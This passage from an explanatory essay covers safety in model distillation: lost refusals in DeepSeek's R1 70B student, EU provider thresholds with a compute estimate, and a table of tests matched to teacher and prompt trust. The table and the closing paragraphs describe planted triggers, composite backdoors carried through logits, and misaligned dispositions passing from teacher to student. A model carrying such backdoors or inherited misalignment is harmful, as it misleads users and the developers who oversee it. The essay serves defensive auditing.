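The best measurements of lost refusals come from the 70B student of R1, and they support the warning only indirectly. DeepSeek distilled that student from its own model, and the refusals it lost came from Meta's safety training of the starting checkpoint, so the measurements don't show how much of a teacher's safety training fails to reach a student. Measuring the effect of the Claude data would require training the same checkpoint with and without it, which only the companies concerned could do. Outsiders can still measure how often the released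 models refuse, which matters most to the public but can't show what distillation contributed.

Others place the responsibility on whoever builds the student. Li, Zhen and colleagues argue that developers must make safety an explicit goal or constraint of distillation and other late training, rather than put it second to general ability. The builder chooses the starting checkpoint, the prompts and any later safety training. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude reword questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. A company that can train its models to do this can also train them to refuse harmful requests. Repairs can take little extra training, as the STAR-1 project showed.

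From this viewpoint, missing safeguards are a sign that the builder didn't add any, and the teacher's developer can't fix that. The two views conflict less than they seem to. The laboratories are most concerned about builders who want a model without safeguards, and telling those builders they are responsible won't change what they do. For a builder who does want a safe model, the technical work and the tests are the same with or without permission from the teacher's developer.

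Under the European Commission's guidelines, whoever develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the market is its provider. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists technical documentation, including details of how the model was developed, among a provider's duties under EU law, although many open-source models are exempt from this duty.

The position is less clear when the builder starts from another company's weights. The European Commission treats the builder as the provider of a new model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the additional training used more than a third as much computation as the original model's training. If the builder can't find out or estimate the original figure, the lowest threshold that applies instead is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or about $3.3\times10^{22}$.

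The 70B student of R1 shows how little this test reveals about safety. DeepSeek's figures imply about 4.3 billion training tokens, or 12.9 billion over three passes. The guidelines estimate training computation as $6PD$, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens:

$$6\times(7\times10^{10})\times(1.29\times10^{10})\approx5.4\times10^{21}$$

This is about a sixth of even the lowest substitute threshold, so by the rough test, DeepSeek's changes would be too small to make it the provider of a new model. Yet the share of safe responses on the code interpreter test fell by 27 points. The guidelines aren't binding and call for a judgement in each case, so a regulator could still decide that the change was significant. A small training run isn't evidence that the original model's safety evaluation still applies.

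### Choosing the tests

The table lists the tests a developer needs, depending on where the teacher and prompts came from. "Own prompts" are prompts no outsider could have altered. "Scores" means logits or the probabilities used in on-policy distillation. Every student needs the refusal test in the first row, and the later rows list the tests to add.

| Teacher | Prompts | Signal | Base model | Main risk | Minimum test |
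|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Own | Text or scores | Shared or different | The student loses refusals it had before | Compare refusal and over-refusal in the starting checkpoint, student and teacher |
| Trusted | Third-party | Text or scores | Shared or different | Someone has planted triggers, perhaps with ready-made answers | Search the data for repeated answers and odd strings, and test any suspected trigger |
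| Untrusted | Own | Text | Different | The teacher's general dispositions pass through its choice of words | Compare with a student of a trusted teacher on decisions that risk harm |
| Untrusted | Own | Text | Shared | The same, probably with stronger transfer | The same comparison, with several training runs and both the training and deployment system prompts |
| Untrusted | Own | Scores | Different | A composite backdoor transfers although no prompt contains the full trigger | Plant a composite backdoor in a copy of the teacher and check whether it reaches a student |
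| Untrusted | Own | Scores | Shared | Composite backdoors and general dispositions both transfer | Both the planted-backdoor test and the comparison with a trusted teacher's student |
| Untrusted | Third-party | Text | Shared or different | The teacher's answers show the planted behaviour openly | Search the data, then run a paired backdoor audit on any suspected trigger, and compare with a trusted teacher's student |
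| Untrusted | Third-party | Scores | Shared or different | All of the above | All of the above, with no claim that unknown backdoors are absent |

Two of the tests need more access than a developer may have. Planting a backdoor in a copy of the teacher requires its weights, so a developer who only rents access to the teacher would have to use a similar open model. The refusal comparison requires the student's checkpoint from before distillation, so a customer who receives only the finished student can measure how often it refuses but can't tell how distillation changed that rate.

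The table also applies only if the starting checkpoint is trusted. A checkpoint downloaded from an unknown source can carry its own backdoor, even if the teacher and prompts are clean.

Changing the training is sometimes easier than running the tests. A developer with an untrusted teacher can train the student on sampled text instead of logits. When researchers compared the two methods, a composite backdoor that passed to students through logits almost never appeared in students trained on text. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, training on text reduced general misalignment only modestly. A trusted teacher reduces both risks, so a slightly weaker model from a known source may be a better teacher.
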